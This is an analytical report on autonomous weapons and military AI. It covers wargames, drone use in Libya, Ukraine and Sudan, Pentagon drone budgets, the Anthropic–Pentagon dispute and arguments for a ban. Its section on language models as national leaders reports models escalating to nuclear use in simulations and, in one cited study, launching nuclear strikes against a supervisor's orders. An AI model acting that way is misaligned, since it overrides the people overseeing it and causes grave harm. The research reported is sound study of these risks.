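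The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, ran another tabletop game with the Hoover Institution, in which experts considered how to prevent such encounters. According to Breaking Defense, the players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for drones and uncrewed vessels even if China refused to join or broke its promises. CNAS (2024) proposed such rules mainly to avoid incidents that might inflame tensions with China. The game did not compare outcomes with and without the rules, so the conclusion is the players' judgement about what would work.

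### When a rival's AI is unknown

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a more controlled game from early 2023. Its 29 players each had at least ten years of national security experience. They played Green State, which had to protect a small ally from Purple State, a nuclear-armed rival with a second-strike capability. The organisers randomly divided the players into two groups. One received an estimate of Purple's AI capabilities, while the other knew only that Purple used AI. The players did not know that Purple was following a script, which escalated steadily from a territorial dispute to missile strikes on airfields and early-warning radars.

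In the first round, the two groups responded with about the same force on average. The informed group chose the mildest responses ten times, compared with four times for the uninformed group. The uninformed group preferred moderate moves that would test Purple's abilities and resolve. These made up 60% of its choices, compared with 36% of the informed group's.

The groups differed most clearly in the third round, after Purple had attacked across the whole region. The uninformed players struck back significantly harder with conventional weapons, reasoning that a decisive response would make up for what they did not know. The groups did not differ significantly in how likely they thought their actions were to cause nuclear escalation.

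CSIS goes too far in arguing that these results run against the view that AI is inherently escalatory, because both groups faced a rival with AI. The game compared knowing about a rival's AI with not knowing, and CSIS recommends adding a version in which the rival has none. With only 29 players, the game could also have missed a moderate effect. Purple followed a script, so the game could not reproduce the process Gubrud fears, in which the two sides' machines react to each other at high speed.

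The game gives some reason to think that secrecy about military AI could make a conventional war more violent. That is a reason to share information about such systems, whether or not states ban any of them.

### Threats that a machine would carry out

RAND's players used autonomy to show resolve, and an experiment on nuclear threats suggests that this can work. A nuclear threat against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out could be suicidal. That danger would not stop a machine programmed to launch. A leader might therefore make the threat more believable by handing the decision to a machine, as a driver in a game of chicken might by throwing the steering wheel out of the car.

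The Soviet Union built something close to such a machine, known as Dead Hand, during the Cold War. Once someone had switched it on, it monitored Soviet territory for signs of a nuclear explosion. If it detected them and had also lost contact with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an official in a protected bunker, so a person still made the last decision.

In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) ran a survey experiment with British members of Parliament and two representative samples of the British public. In their scenario, Russia has invaded Estonia and warns NATO countries not to give certain kinds of military help. Each respondent read one randomly chosen version of the warning. Some versions were ambiguous, some explicitly threatened nuclear use under human control, and some said that an automated system would carry out the threat.

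Explicit nuclear threats were more believable than ambiguous ones, and respondents were more willing to give in to them. All three samples also provided some, though inconsistent, evidence that automation made a threat more believable or more effective. Compared with an ambiguous warning, automation also made the public see the threatening country as more dangerous, support higher military spending and become less favourable to nuclear disarmament, reactions that could feed an arms race.

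Members of the public thought an automated threat was more likely to lead to accidental nuclear use than a threat under human control, but the members of Parliament did not. Horowitz elsewhere expects leaders to avoid automating because they fear losing control. If politicians do not see a greater risk of accidents, that restraint may be weaker than he hopes.

The experiment measured whether people expected an accident, so it cannot show whether a government would accept "our software malfunctioned" as an excuse, as Leys suggested it might. Respondents also faced no real danger, and may have answered more boldly or cautiously than they would act in a war. Schwartz and Horowitz leave conventional weapons to future research. Still, their results suggest that rivals could have a reason to automate even where speed brings no military advantage.

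### Language models as national leaders

Researchers have also had large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play national leaders. In an early study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make military and foreign policy decisions for invented nations. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, report that all five showed some escalation, sometimes sudden, but that peaceful actions were more common and violent or nuclear ones were rare. A 2025 study of 12 newer models found that some launched nuclear strikes in defiance of a supervisor's orders.

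*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compares the responses of 107 national security experts with those of players simulated by language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts and were strongly affected by changes to the scenario. The game offered no nuclear options, so it cannot show whether experts would be more reluctant than models to use nuclear weapons.

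In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Both sides moved at the same time. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to an attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

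In 95% of the 21 games, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use, meaning a limited strike on a military target. The table shows how often each model reached the main thresholds in its 14 games.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Threat against cities or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
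| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The first column probably overstates actual nuclear use a little, because it covers everything at or above a limited strike on Payne's scale. Two of the higher steps are threats to attack cities, which a model could make without having fired a nuclear weapon.

When one side took a nuclear-level action, its opponent de-escalated on the next move only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The most accommodating action the models took was to return all forces to their starting positions, which made up about 7% of actions.

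### What the models had been told

GPT-5.2's behavior depended heavily on whether its instructions set a deadline. In scenarios without one, it lost every game and reached the tactical nuclear level in only 17% of them. In scenarios with a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it reached that level in every game and won 75% of them. Its opponents had learned to predict restraint and did not predict the escalation.

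The deadline scenarios were more alarming in other ways, as Payne acknowledges, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. In one, whoever struck first would probably survive and hesitation meant "total annihilation". In another, defeat would destroy the regime and "all options must be considered". A cautious human player might also have escalated in such extreme crises.

The scoring favoured escalation as well. Each turn, the side that chose the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Threats against cities had their full effect only after one side had crossed the nuclear threshold. The models could not see the numbers behind the options, but they could see who was gaining ground. Payne suggests that the models may have refused to concede because of their training or an excessive concern for reputation,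 but a simpler explanation for at least part of this behaviour is that conceding tended to lose the game.

Payne also added accidents. An action at the nuclear level had a 5% to 15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe, and only the side responsible knew that this was unintended. Such accidents occurred in 86% of games. Three games reached all-out nuclear war, but a model chose it in only one, which was Gemini's. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a final warning and a campaign of tactical strikes, and the accident rule escalated each to all-out war. A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, criticised the attention paid to the models' decisions when accidents had caused two of the three wars.

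Payne's simulation comes closest to Gubrud's argument in its accidents, because the other side had to respond without knowing whether the escalation was deliberate. But Payne's accidents could only escalate the conflict, and he set their rate himself, so the games can show how models react to an accident but not how likely one is.

### A different test with a different answer

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found much less nuclear use. Researchers at CSIS and the company Scale AI wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and gave them to eight models as multiple-choice questions. They varied which country the model was advising and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time, but nuclear threats 8% to 22% of the time, depending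 on the model.

Part of the gap between 2% and Payne's 95% arises because the first is a rate per choice and the second is a rate per game. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, so the two sides together made about 31 choices per game. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear use, 1 − 0.98³¹, or about 47%, of games would include it at least once. The rest must have other causes, such as the scoring, the opponent's escalation and the more desperate scenarios.

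The models were also inconsistent. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time, and for 24% of the questions a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States, though Jensen and colleagues caution that this difference may partly reflect real differences in doctrine. Adding sentences that said the state's survival was at stake and raised the option of a nuclear strike had a smaller effect, at most about eight percentage points.

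The benchmark included 25 scenarios about arms control, in which Gemini and the Chinese model GLM declined to cooperate about 70% of the time. But the models could only choose between cooperating and not cooperating. When the researchers repeated a small sample of the questions with a "none of the above" option, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, and in all 14 they proposed conditional cooperation. The escalation questions may have a similar problem, because they did not let a model negotiate, consult allies or ask for more information.

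### Whether the models or the games cause escalation

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the texts that models learn from. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and their private doubts rarely appear in training data. Panda and Reddie conclude that games between models show how models behave but reveal very little about how people would.

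League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suspect that the design of war games leads AI models to escalate. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, they had models play two nuclear powers with a border dispute. The models set their own aims and described their moves freely instead of picking from a list. The models avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons. The analysts ran each version only a few times and cannot say whether letting the models describe their own moves also mattered.

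The explanations are compatible, since an aggressive goal may bring out reasoning from the training texts. The language of the instructions can also affect what models recommend. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) put nine models in a game where only their side had nuclear weapons, and varied only the language. According to Jensen and colleagues, some recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. It is therefore hard to attribute a general "tendency to escalate" to any model without specifying what it was asked to do and how.

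Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people play the same scenarios, so their figures cannot show that models are more warlike than humans. People have also escalated in war games. According to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025), the American game Proud Prophet ended in a simulated nuclear exchange in 1983 and helped turn US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation.

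### Advising a leader and guiding a weapon

"No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). He is concerned about models advising human strategists, which he says is already happening. Such a model reads reports and suggests a course of action, which a leader can question or ignore. The software in an autonomous weapon interprets sensor readings and may fire within a fraction of a second.

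Language models that advise leaders can also fail in different ways from autonomous weapons. An adviser model may put too much weight on looking tough. A drone may misread its sensors, but it does not judge whether its country should concede a province. Payne's 95% is therefore not an estimate of how often opposing swarms would start a war. A ban on autonomous weapons would also not prevent a president from consulting a language model.

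The simulations are still relevant to the ban. After a clash between autonomous weapons, leaders might have hours to decide on a response, but that time would help less if their advisers' software readily proposed nuclear threats and automation bias led them to trust it.

Language models may also not remain advisers. Fujimoto and Benz note that defence contractors already sell command software that assigns tasks to drones, and have partnered with leading AI companies. They expect the AI companies' models to become part of such tools. If a model then selected targets and sent drones to attack them without an operator's approval, it would be part of an autonomous weapon, and it would be very hard to test because it behaves inconsistently from one run to the next.

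Researchers have mostly used experiments on the weapons themselves to study other questions. Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020), in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, adapted a commercial board game to include remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles. They studied how the vehicles would perform in a battle between two companies of troops, not whether the vehicles might start one. A direct test of Gubrud's argument would place two automated forces close together in a crisis, feed them occasional false alarms, and compare many runs in which the weapons could fire freely with many in which a person had to approve the first shot.

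## What armed forces have built and used since 2016

Gubrud forecast that the major powers would race to build weapons that choose their own targets. Kallenborn (2025) notes in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* that by March 2025 Russia and Ukraine had each built and fielded more than a million drones. The United States now wants to spend tens of billions of dollars on its own drones. People still seem to choose the targets for most of these drones. The evidence is therefore stronger for a race in drones than for a race in autonomy, although new software could make many existing drones more autonomous.

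### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known report of autonomous use comes from Libya's second civil war. In March 2021, a United Nations panel reported that the Libyan government's side had used the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, against supply convoys and retreating soldiers. It said the drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" their targets, apparently without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous.

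Just Security notes that STM, the Turkish company that makes the Kargu-2, disputes this and says that a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes. Ismail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence industry agency, also denied that anyone had used the Kargu-2 in this way, but according to Kallenborn he acknowledged that Turkish drones could carry the technology.

The panel's wording does not establish whether the drone used in Libya was acting as an autonomous weapon. "Remotely engaged" could describe a strike by a distant pilot. Even without a data link, the drone might have been homing in on a target that an operator had already chosen, rather than searching for its own as an autonomous weapon would. An investigator would need the drone's software or flight records to tell which happened. The allegation is credible, but nobody has publicly confirmed it.

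### Autonomy in the war in Ukraine

Much of the autonomy used in Ukraine helps guide drones in the last part of their flight. Russia's Lancet attack drones carry commercial Nvidia computing modules that recognise targets in this final phase, according to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*. An operator flew early versions of the American Switchblade 600 until the final dive, but the drone could pursue a chosen target if it lost contact with the operator.

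In June 2025 Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with small quadcopters in an operation it called Spiderweb. Operators picked the final targets on their screens. If a drone lost its radio signal, it could correct its course, use its camera to identify and rank targets, and detonate on impact. Ranking targets is close to selecting them, but people seem to have made the choice in this attack.

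The V2U, a Russian attack drone that appeared in February 2025, is the strongest candidate for a fully autonomous weapon. It can reportedly find, select and attack a target without an operator, even where jamming blocks radio signals. The claim that it is autonomous comes from Ukrainian intelligence, which has an interest in stressing the danger but is also well placed to examine drones that crash in Ukraine. Even if the claim is true, it does not show how often Russia uses the V2U without an operator choosing the target.

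Some of the most widely used AI in the Ukraine war only suggests targets for people to approve. Ukraine's Avengers software scans drone video and was flagging about 12,000 Russian targets a week in 2024, or roughly 70 an hour. That pace could encourage people to approve its suggestions too readily.

| Case | What the software reportedly did | Evidence that it selected targets and attacked them |
|---|---|---|
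| Kargu-2, Libya | Attacked without a data link | A UN panel's report, disputed by Turkey |
| V2U, Russia | Found, selected and attacked targets | Ukrainian intelligence |
| Lancet, Russia | Recognised targets in the final phase of flight | None for independent selection |
| Spiderweb drones, Ukraine | Steered and ranked targets after losing the signal | None; operators chose the targets |
| Avengers, Ukraine | Flagged possible targets in video | None; it only makes suggestions |

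Gubrud expected the speed of combat to push commanders into letting machines decide. In Ukraine, jamming seems to have mattered at least as much, because a drone that loses its radio link must finish the attack by itself or fail. This is a problem for his case for a mutual ban. A ban would remove the pressure to match an autonomous enemy's reactions, but an enemy that obeyed it could still jam radio links, so each side would still gain from autonomous drones. The Russian and Ukrainian armies also avoid jamming without autonomy, by flying drones on fibre-optic cables.

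### Sudan, Gaza and Iran

Semi-autonomous drones have killed civilians in Sudan, Gaza and Ukraine, according to KPBS's *Killer robots* (November 2026). The United Nations attributes 80% of the civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026 to drones. People still controlled these weapons, though from a distance, so the figure shows how much harm cheap drones can do with human operators. It is not evidence that machines are choosing whom to kill.

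In the 2026 war with Iran, the American military used AI mainly for the steps before and after firing weapons. Just Security describes software that automated such steps or advised on them. NDTV quotes a Pentagon official who said in June that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". No public report has contradicted the official's statement about offensive weapons.

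### From Replicator to the Autonomous Warfare Command

The first large American programme fell short of its target. In August 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator to field several thousand cheap uncrewed systems within two years, and it requested $500 million for it in fiscal year 2025. By the deadline in August 2025, officials put deliveries in the hundreds (DefenseScoop, 2025), and Responsible Statecraft cites the same estimate from the Congressional Research Service. But a former director of the programme said it had been on track to meet its goal when he left a few months earlier, according to *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline* (Maher, 2025).

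The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group has since absorbed Replicator. The Pentagon requested $53.6 billion for the group for fiscal 2027, about 237 times its 2026 budget of $225.9 million, though that ratio exaggerates the growth. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request combines all the department's uncrewed efforts for the first time, and that the group would have up to five years to spend the money (*Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight*). That would average $10.7 billion a year. The total request for drones and defences against them is a better measure. *Trump's FY27 Budget Proposal Includes $1.5T for Pentagon* (Edwards, 2026) puts it at more than $74 billion, triple the 2026 level.

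Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, breaks down the $53.6 billion:

- $16.9 billion to buy uncrewed systems
- $14.4 billion for defences against them
- $13.5 billion for moving supplies under attack
- $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy"
- $4.3 billion for personnel and institutions

In October 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also sought about $50 billion through budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass spending by a simple majority. He expected the Pentagon to have hundreds of thousands of one-way attack drones that year and millions later. By early December the White House budget director had acknowledged that a large defence bill was unlikely to pass this way, according to Defense Daily's *Definitized Contracts For Mult-Year Munitions Deals Coming Soon, Duffey Says*. The United States may therefore build far fewer drones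 than Hegseth expected.

Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, as The Straits Times reported in *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. A four-star officer would lead it and bring the military's scattered drone projects together. Under an internal memo of 30 November, a commander must be proposed to the president by 7 January 2027, and the command is to begin operating on 1 October 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, quotes the command's mission, which includes building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange". The stated aim is to have many cheap machines, but these need not select their own targets.

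The command does not exist yet. The president can create it under existing law, but its special budget and purchasing powers may need legislation, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. A Senate committee has proposed a similar command with narrower powers. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* describes doubts in the House.

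The US Army is setting up its own command for unmanned and autonomous warfare and wants to prioritize fielding autonomous artillery, missiles and combat vehicles by fiscal 2028, according to Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026). "Autonomous" in these plans would also cover a vehicle that drives itself but fires only on a soldier's order, which would not be an autonomous weapon.

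Comparable budget figures for America's rivals are hard to obtain, because China publishes only broad categories of defence spending and Russia keeps much of its military budget secret. Production gives some idea of the scale. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* cites estimates that China supplies 80% of the critical electronics in Russian drones, and that North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to a Russian factory that makes Iranian-designed attack drones. Ryan writes in *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command* that Ukraine and Russia also created separate drone organisations before the United States announced its autonomous warfare command.

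### What American policy permits

American policy still allows autonomous weapons and does not require a human in the loop. The Department of Defense replaced its 2012 directive in January 2023 but kept its purpose of reducing the likelihood and consequences of failures. The definition of autonomous weapons now refers to intervention by "an operator" instead of "a human operator", the 2012 wording quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. This change probably matters little, because the new directive keeps the standard of "appropriate" human judgment.

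Larger changes may follow from a memorandum President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, which ordered an update to the directive within 90 days. The memorandum also requires a yearly review and reverses several oversight requirements from the Biden administration, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). It calls for reliable, controllable AI, as Edwards (2026) notes in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*. The deadline passed in early September, but no revised directive appears to have come out by early December.

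Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that rapidly updating the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons could put American and allied forces at risk. He asked what the Pentagon would do to limit that risk if it shortened testing or made it harder for commanders to exercise judgment. The existing directive requires limits on where a weapon operates and a way to stop it, both of which would help contain an accidental clash. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the rules work, because the Pentagon has said little about which weapons have gone through its review.

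For an October 2026 study, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of which identify targets. It compared their work with 2021 guidelines for responsible AI. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four officials said their projects' requirements did not align with the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the systems after deployment. Most had taken at least first steps to comply, and some projects were at an early stage. The office responsible for teaching the guidelines had filled only three of ten posts. These findings weaken Horowitz's argument that militaries' own interest in reliable weapons will make them careful, but they do not show that the Pentagon skipped a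 weapons review, because the guidelines are separate from the directive on autonomous weapons.

### The dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic disagreed over issues including the use of Anthropic's model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon was already using Claude on classified networks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force.

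The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company challenged the designation in court. By October it was asking the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear the case, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*. The Pentagon says its AI does not select targets by itself, so the dispute seems to have been about future uses and who may set limits on them.

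Trump's June memorandum favours the government on that question. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), contracts must prevent suppliers from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval, and agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. A company can still decline to sell its model, but others may supply theirs instead, and an autonomous drone does not need a large language model. A supplier's refusal is therefore a much weaker restraint than a treaty would be, particularly on a rival country.

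### Arms race or ordinary modernisation

Buying a million drones because a rival has a million would be part of an arms race, while buying them because they have become cheap and useful would be ordinary modernisation. If there is an arms race, each side's purchases should respond to the other's, spending should grow unusually fast, and the weapons should take up a rising share of the budget. The distinction matters for a ban because only a government that is buying to match its rival would lose its reason to buy if the rival promised restraint.

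American officials say they are reacting to rivals. Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defence secretary who launched Replicator, presented it as an answer to China's advantage in numbers. In a July 2025 memo, Hegseth wrote that "our adversaries have a head start" in small drones and promised American dominance by the end of 2027, as Military Times reported in *Hegseth calls for extensive reforms to Pentagon drone-buying practices* (2025). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* cites the threat from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea to justify its spending. Gubrud described the reverse pattern in 2016, when Russia and China were imitating the United States.

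But officials who want funding have a reason to stress what rivals are doing. They also had other reasons to buy drones. Hegseth mentioned cheap computing and commercial manufacturing, and the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East showed that cheap drones work. It is harder to tell whether China is speeding up in response to the United States. Russia and Ukraine clearly respond to each other, and their war has cut development times from years to months. But they were already at war, so their competition is not evidence of whether a peacetime arms race would lead to war.

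The Pentagon's $1.5 trillion request would triple the money for drones and defences against them and raise the department's total budget by 42%, far above the 10% annual growth that Scharre used to identify an arms race. But this is one country's request for one year, and it includes missile defence and many other programmes. Diehl's test for an arms race requires fast growth on both sides over three years.

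The $74 billion is only about 5% of the total request, and the $4.5 billion for collaborative autonomy is about 0.3%. More than a quarter of the $53.6 billion would pay for stopping drones. The Senate committee adds that its proposed defence budget would be 3.22% of the economy, well below the Cold War average. However, a race in software might barely show up in these figures.

The United States therefore looks like one side of an arms race in drones. There is no proof yet that China is responding in the same way, or that countries are racing to let machines choose targets. Gubrud was right that fear of falling behind would drive military programmes, but so far that fear has mostly led to plans for more drones.

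*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, published in August 2026, reaches a similarly divided conclusion about whether smaller wars make a war between great powers more likely. The researchers consider it "close to certain" that smaller wars speed up the development and spread of military AI, and they point to the exchange of battlefield lessons among China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. They think it plausible but uncertain that this raises the risk of great-power war, and the increase may be modest. One reason for doubt is that states may be modernising side by side instead of reacting to each other. They also note that arms races are most dangerous between established rivals, which is a reason to worry about the United States and China.

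### Whether drones favour attack or defence

The same researchers see the heavy losses in armoured assaults in Ukraine as a sign that cheap drones may favour the defender. If so, an arms race might make both sides more secure.

Drones can help a defender hold ground while also making it easier to attack radars and airfields. Iran's cheap drones forced the United States and its allies to fire expensive interceptors, as Fox News describes in *Pentagon jumps from $225M to $55B on drones*. Benjamin Jensen of CSIS told Task & Purpose about "$100,000 drones destroying multi-million dollar radars". Ukraine and Israel have both launched damaging drone attacks from behind enemy lines.

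The cost of such an attack depends on how many drones get through. Suppose a radar costs $5 million, each drone costs $100,000, and one hit destroys the radar. If defences stop 90% of the drones, an attacker needs ten on average, which cost $1 million. If defences stop 98%, the attacker needs 50, which cost as much as the radar. Better and cheaper defences could remove the attacker's advantage, so the $14.4 billion for defences against drones is the most reassuring part of the American request. A government might still pay more than a radar is worth if destroying it would blind an enemy at the start of a war.

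The threat to radars and airfields matters more for nuclear stability than the threat to tanks. Some of the airfields that Ukraine attacked in Operation Spiderweb housed bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, which is some evidence that a limited attack on part of a nuclear force need not lead to nuclear war. But Russia still had its missiles and submarines, and it knew that Ukraine could not follow up with a nuclear strike. It might have reacted differently to the same attack from the United States.

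### A decade without an accidental war

No war since 2016 is publicly known to have begun because autonomous weapons fired by mistake. There is also no public record of opposing swarms triggering each other in a crisis, as Altmann and Sauer feared. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* reports that nobody has yet fielded fully autonomous swarms, and Fox News describes coordination on that scale as an unsolved technical problem.

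This is weak evidence that the weapons are safe. The table shows how likely a decade without such a war would be if the chance of one were the same every year and independent from one year to the next.

| Annual chance of an accidental war | Chance of ten years without one |
|---|---|
| 1% | 90% |
| 5% | 60% |
| 10% | 35% |
| 26% | 5% |

A decade without an accidental war would be surprising only if the annual risk were above roughly 26%. Even a 1% annual risk, which would usually produce no such war in ten years, would mean about a 40% chance of at least one over 50 years.

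The danger also hardly existed for most of the decade, though the calculation assumes it was present throughout. Gubrud's scenario requires the automated forces of two nuclear powers to meet in a crisis with standing permission to fire. Libya, Sudan and Ukraine were already at war when the drones arrived, so those conflicts could not show whether autonomous weapons would start a war. If the conditions for such an accident had existed for only two years, even a 10% annual risk would have left an 81% chance of avoiding one.

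Cold War history raises the same difficulty. Dozens of proxy wars never led to direct war between the superpowers. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* attributes this to successful management of a high risk, but a low risk would have produced the same result.

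## Whether autonomous weapons could be used for mass killing

Gubrud worried about unintended war, but Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, is more concerned that someone could deliberately use autonomous weapons to kill very large numbers of people. He made this argument to diplomats at the CCW talks in 2015 and set it out most fully in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in 2022.

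Russell argues that autonomous weapons could be used for mass killing because they need no human supervision. They could also be much smaller and cheaper than tanks or attack helicopters, because they carry no crew. A buyer could launch as many as he could afford at once, so the number of victims would depend on the supply of weapons, not on how many people were willing to fight. Russell expects the result to be "cheap, selective, scalable weapons of mass destruction".

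Russell uses "selective" to mean that an attacker could program the weapons to kill only certain people, such as the men and older boys in a city or the members of one religious group. The buildings would survive and there would be no radiation. The killing could also grow from ten people to a hundred thousand without crossing an obvious line, such as the first use of a nuclear weapon. Russell came to think that campaigners were wrong to concentrate on machines that kill civilians by accident.

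### How many people an attack would need

In an interview with Crowder (2017) for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Russell compared autonomous weapons to Google, which can serve a billion customers without a billion employees because its software repeats the same steps for each one. By comparison, Bondar and Mande estimate that in Ukraine it typically takes three to six people to hit one target with a piloted drone. The last column of the table assumes, purely for illustration, that one person could look after 100 autonomous weapons.

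| Targets attacked at once | People needed with piloted drones | People needed with autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 to 60 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 to 6,000 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 300,000 to 600,000 | 1,000 |

Russell told Crowder that anyone using only a few dozen drones might as well have people fly them, and that autonomy becomes necessary only with tens of thousands of drones.

The "small group" behind such an attack would still need enough people to buy, store, maintain and move the machines. By the table's figures, an attack on 100,000 targets would take an organisation of 1,000 people, which is tiny compared with an army but much larger than most terrorist cells, and hard to keep secret.

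Piloted drones can also kill on a large scale if their crews have enough time. A hundred crews each making one attack a day would carry out 36,500 attacks in a year. Autonomy therefore adds more to the number of people an attacker can kill at once than to the number it can kill over a long war. It also reduces the number of people who might refuse to take part or warn the victims.

### From the open letter to *Slaughterbots*

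In July 2015, Russell and other researchers publicly called for a ban in the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter*. The institute, a non-profit co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark, is concerned with risks from powerful technologies. More than 4,600 AI researchers and nearly 27,000 other people signed the letter.

The letter predicted that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Unlike nuclear weapons, they need no rare materials, so every significant military power could mass-produce them, and they would then reach terrorists, dictators and warlords. The letter named the selective killing of an ethnic group as one possible use, but it did not call them weapons of mass destruction. Its comparison with a rifle also suggests a different danger from the one Russell describes. Kalashnikovs have killed so many people because so many people carry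 them, while Russell's argument is that autonomous weapons could kill many people with hardly anyone operating them.

A week later Peter Asaro, a co-founder of ICRAC, supported the letter in Scientific American's *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*. Despite its title, the essay describes mass destruction mainly as the unpredictable result of machines fighting machines, which is closer to Gubrud's argument than to Russell's. Asaro noted that Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell had warned about nuclear weapons ten years after the bombing of Hiroshima, and he wanted governments to act sooner this time. The journalist Evan Ackerman disagreed in IEEE Spectrum, arguing that no ban could stop people from building such weapons and that engineers should try to make armed robots behave ethically.

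Russell concluded that officials and the public still did not understand the danger. One senior US defence official had assured him that autonomous weapons would not take over the world like Skynet, the malevolent computer in the *Terminator* films, but Russell was not worried about that. He therefore proposed a short film, which the Future of Life Institute paid for. *Slaughterbots* came out in November 2017, and its makers showed it at that month's CCW meeting.

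In the film, an arms company's chief executive shows an audience a palm-sized drone that recognises faces and boasts that a $25 million order could kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use such drones to kill members of the US Congress and student activists. The drones were computer graphics, but many of Russell's colleagues in AI thought the sales pitch was real. Russia's ambassador angrily told Russell that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years, but Russell thought a wartime crash programme could produce them in less than two years. Britain's defence ministry had already judged fully autonomous weapons probably feasible in some air and naval settings, according to the World Economic Forum's *Robots in war* (2016).

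The two parts of the film support different claims. Killing half a city would be mass destruction, while the attacks on politicians and students are assassinations and massacres. Russell himself reckons that the smaller of these attacks would not need autonomy.

### Scharre's critique and the exchange that followed

Paul Scharre replied in December 2017. In CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he called the film effective propaganda but a very poor argument for a ban. He agreed that the technology existed. His objection was to four assumptions about how people would use it, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes in full:

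- Governments will mass-produce small lethal drones for use as weapons of mass destruction.
- Nobody has an effective defence against them.
- Governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists are able to carry out large, coordinated attacks.

Scharre thought these ranged from "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful". He argued that every military technology has a countermeasure and that the US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam or trap small drones. Even chicken wire could stop the drones in the film.

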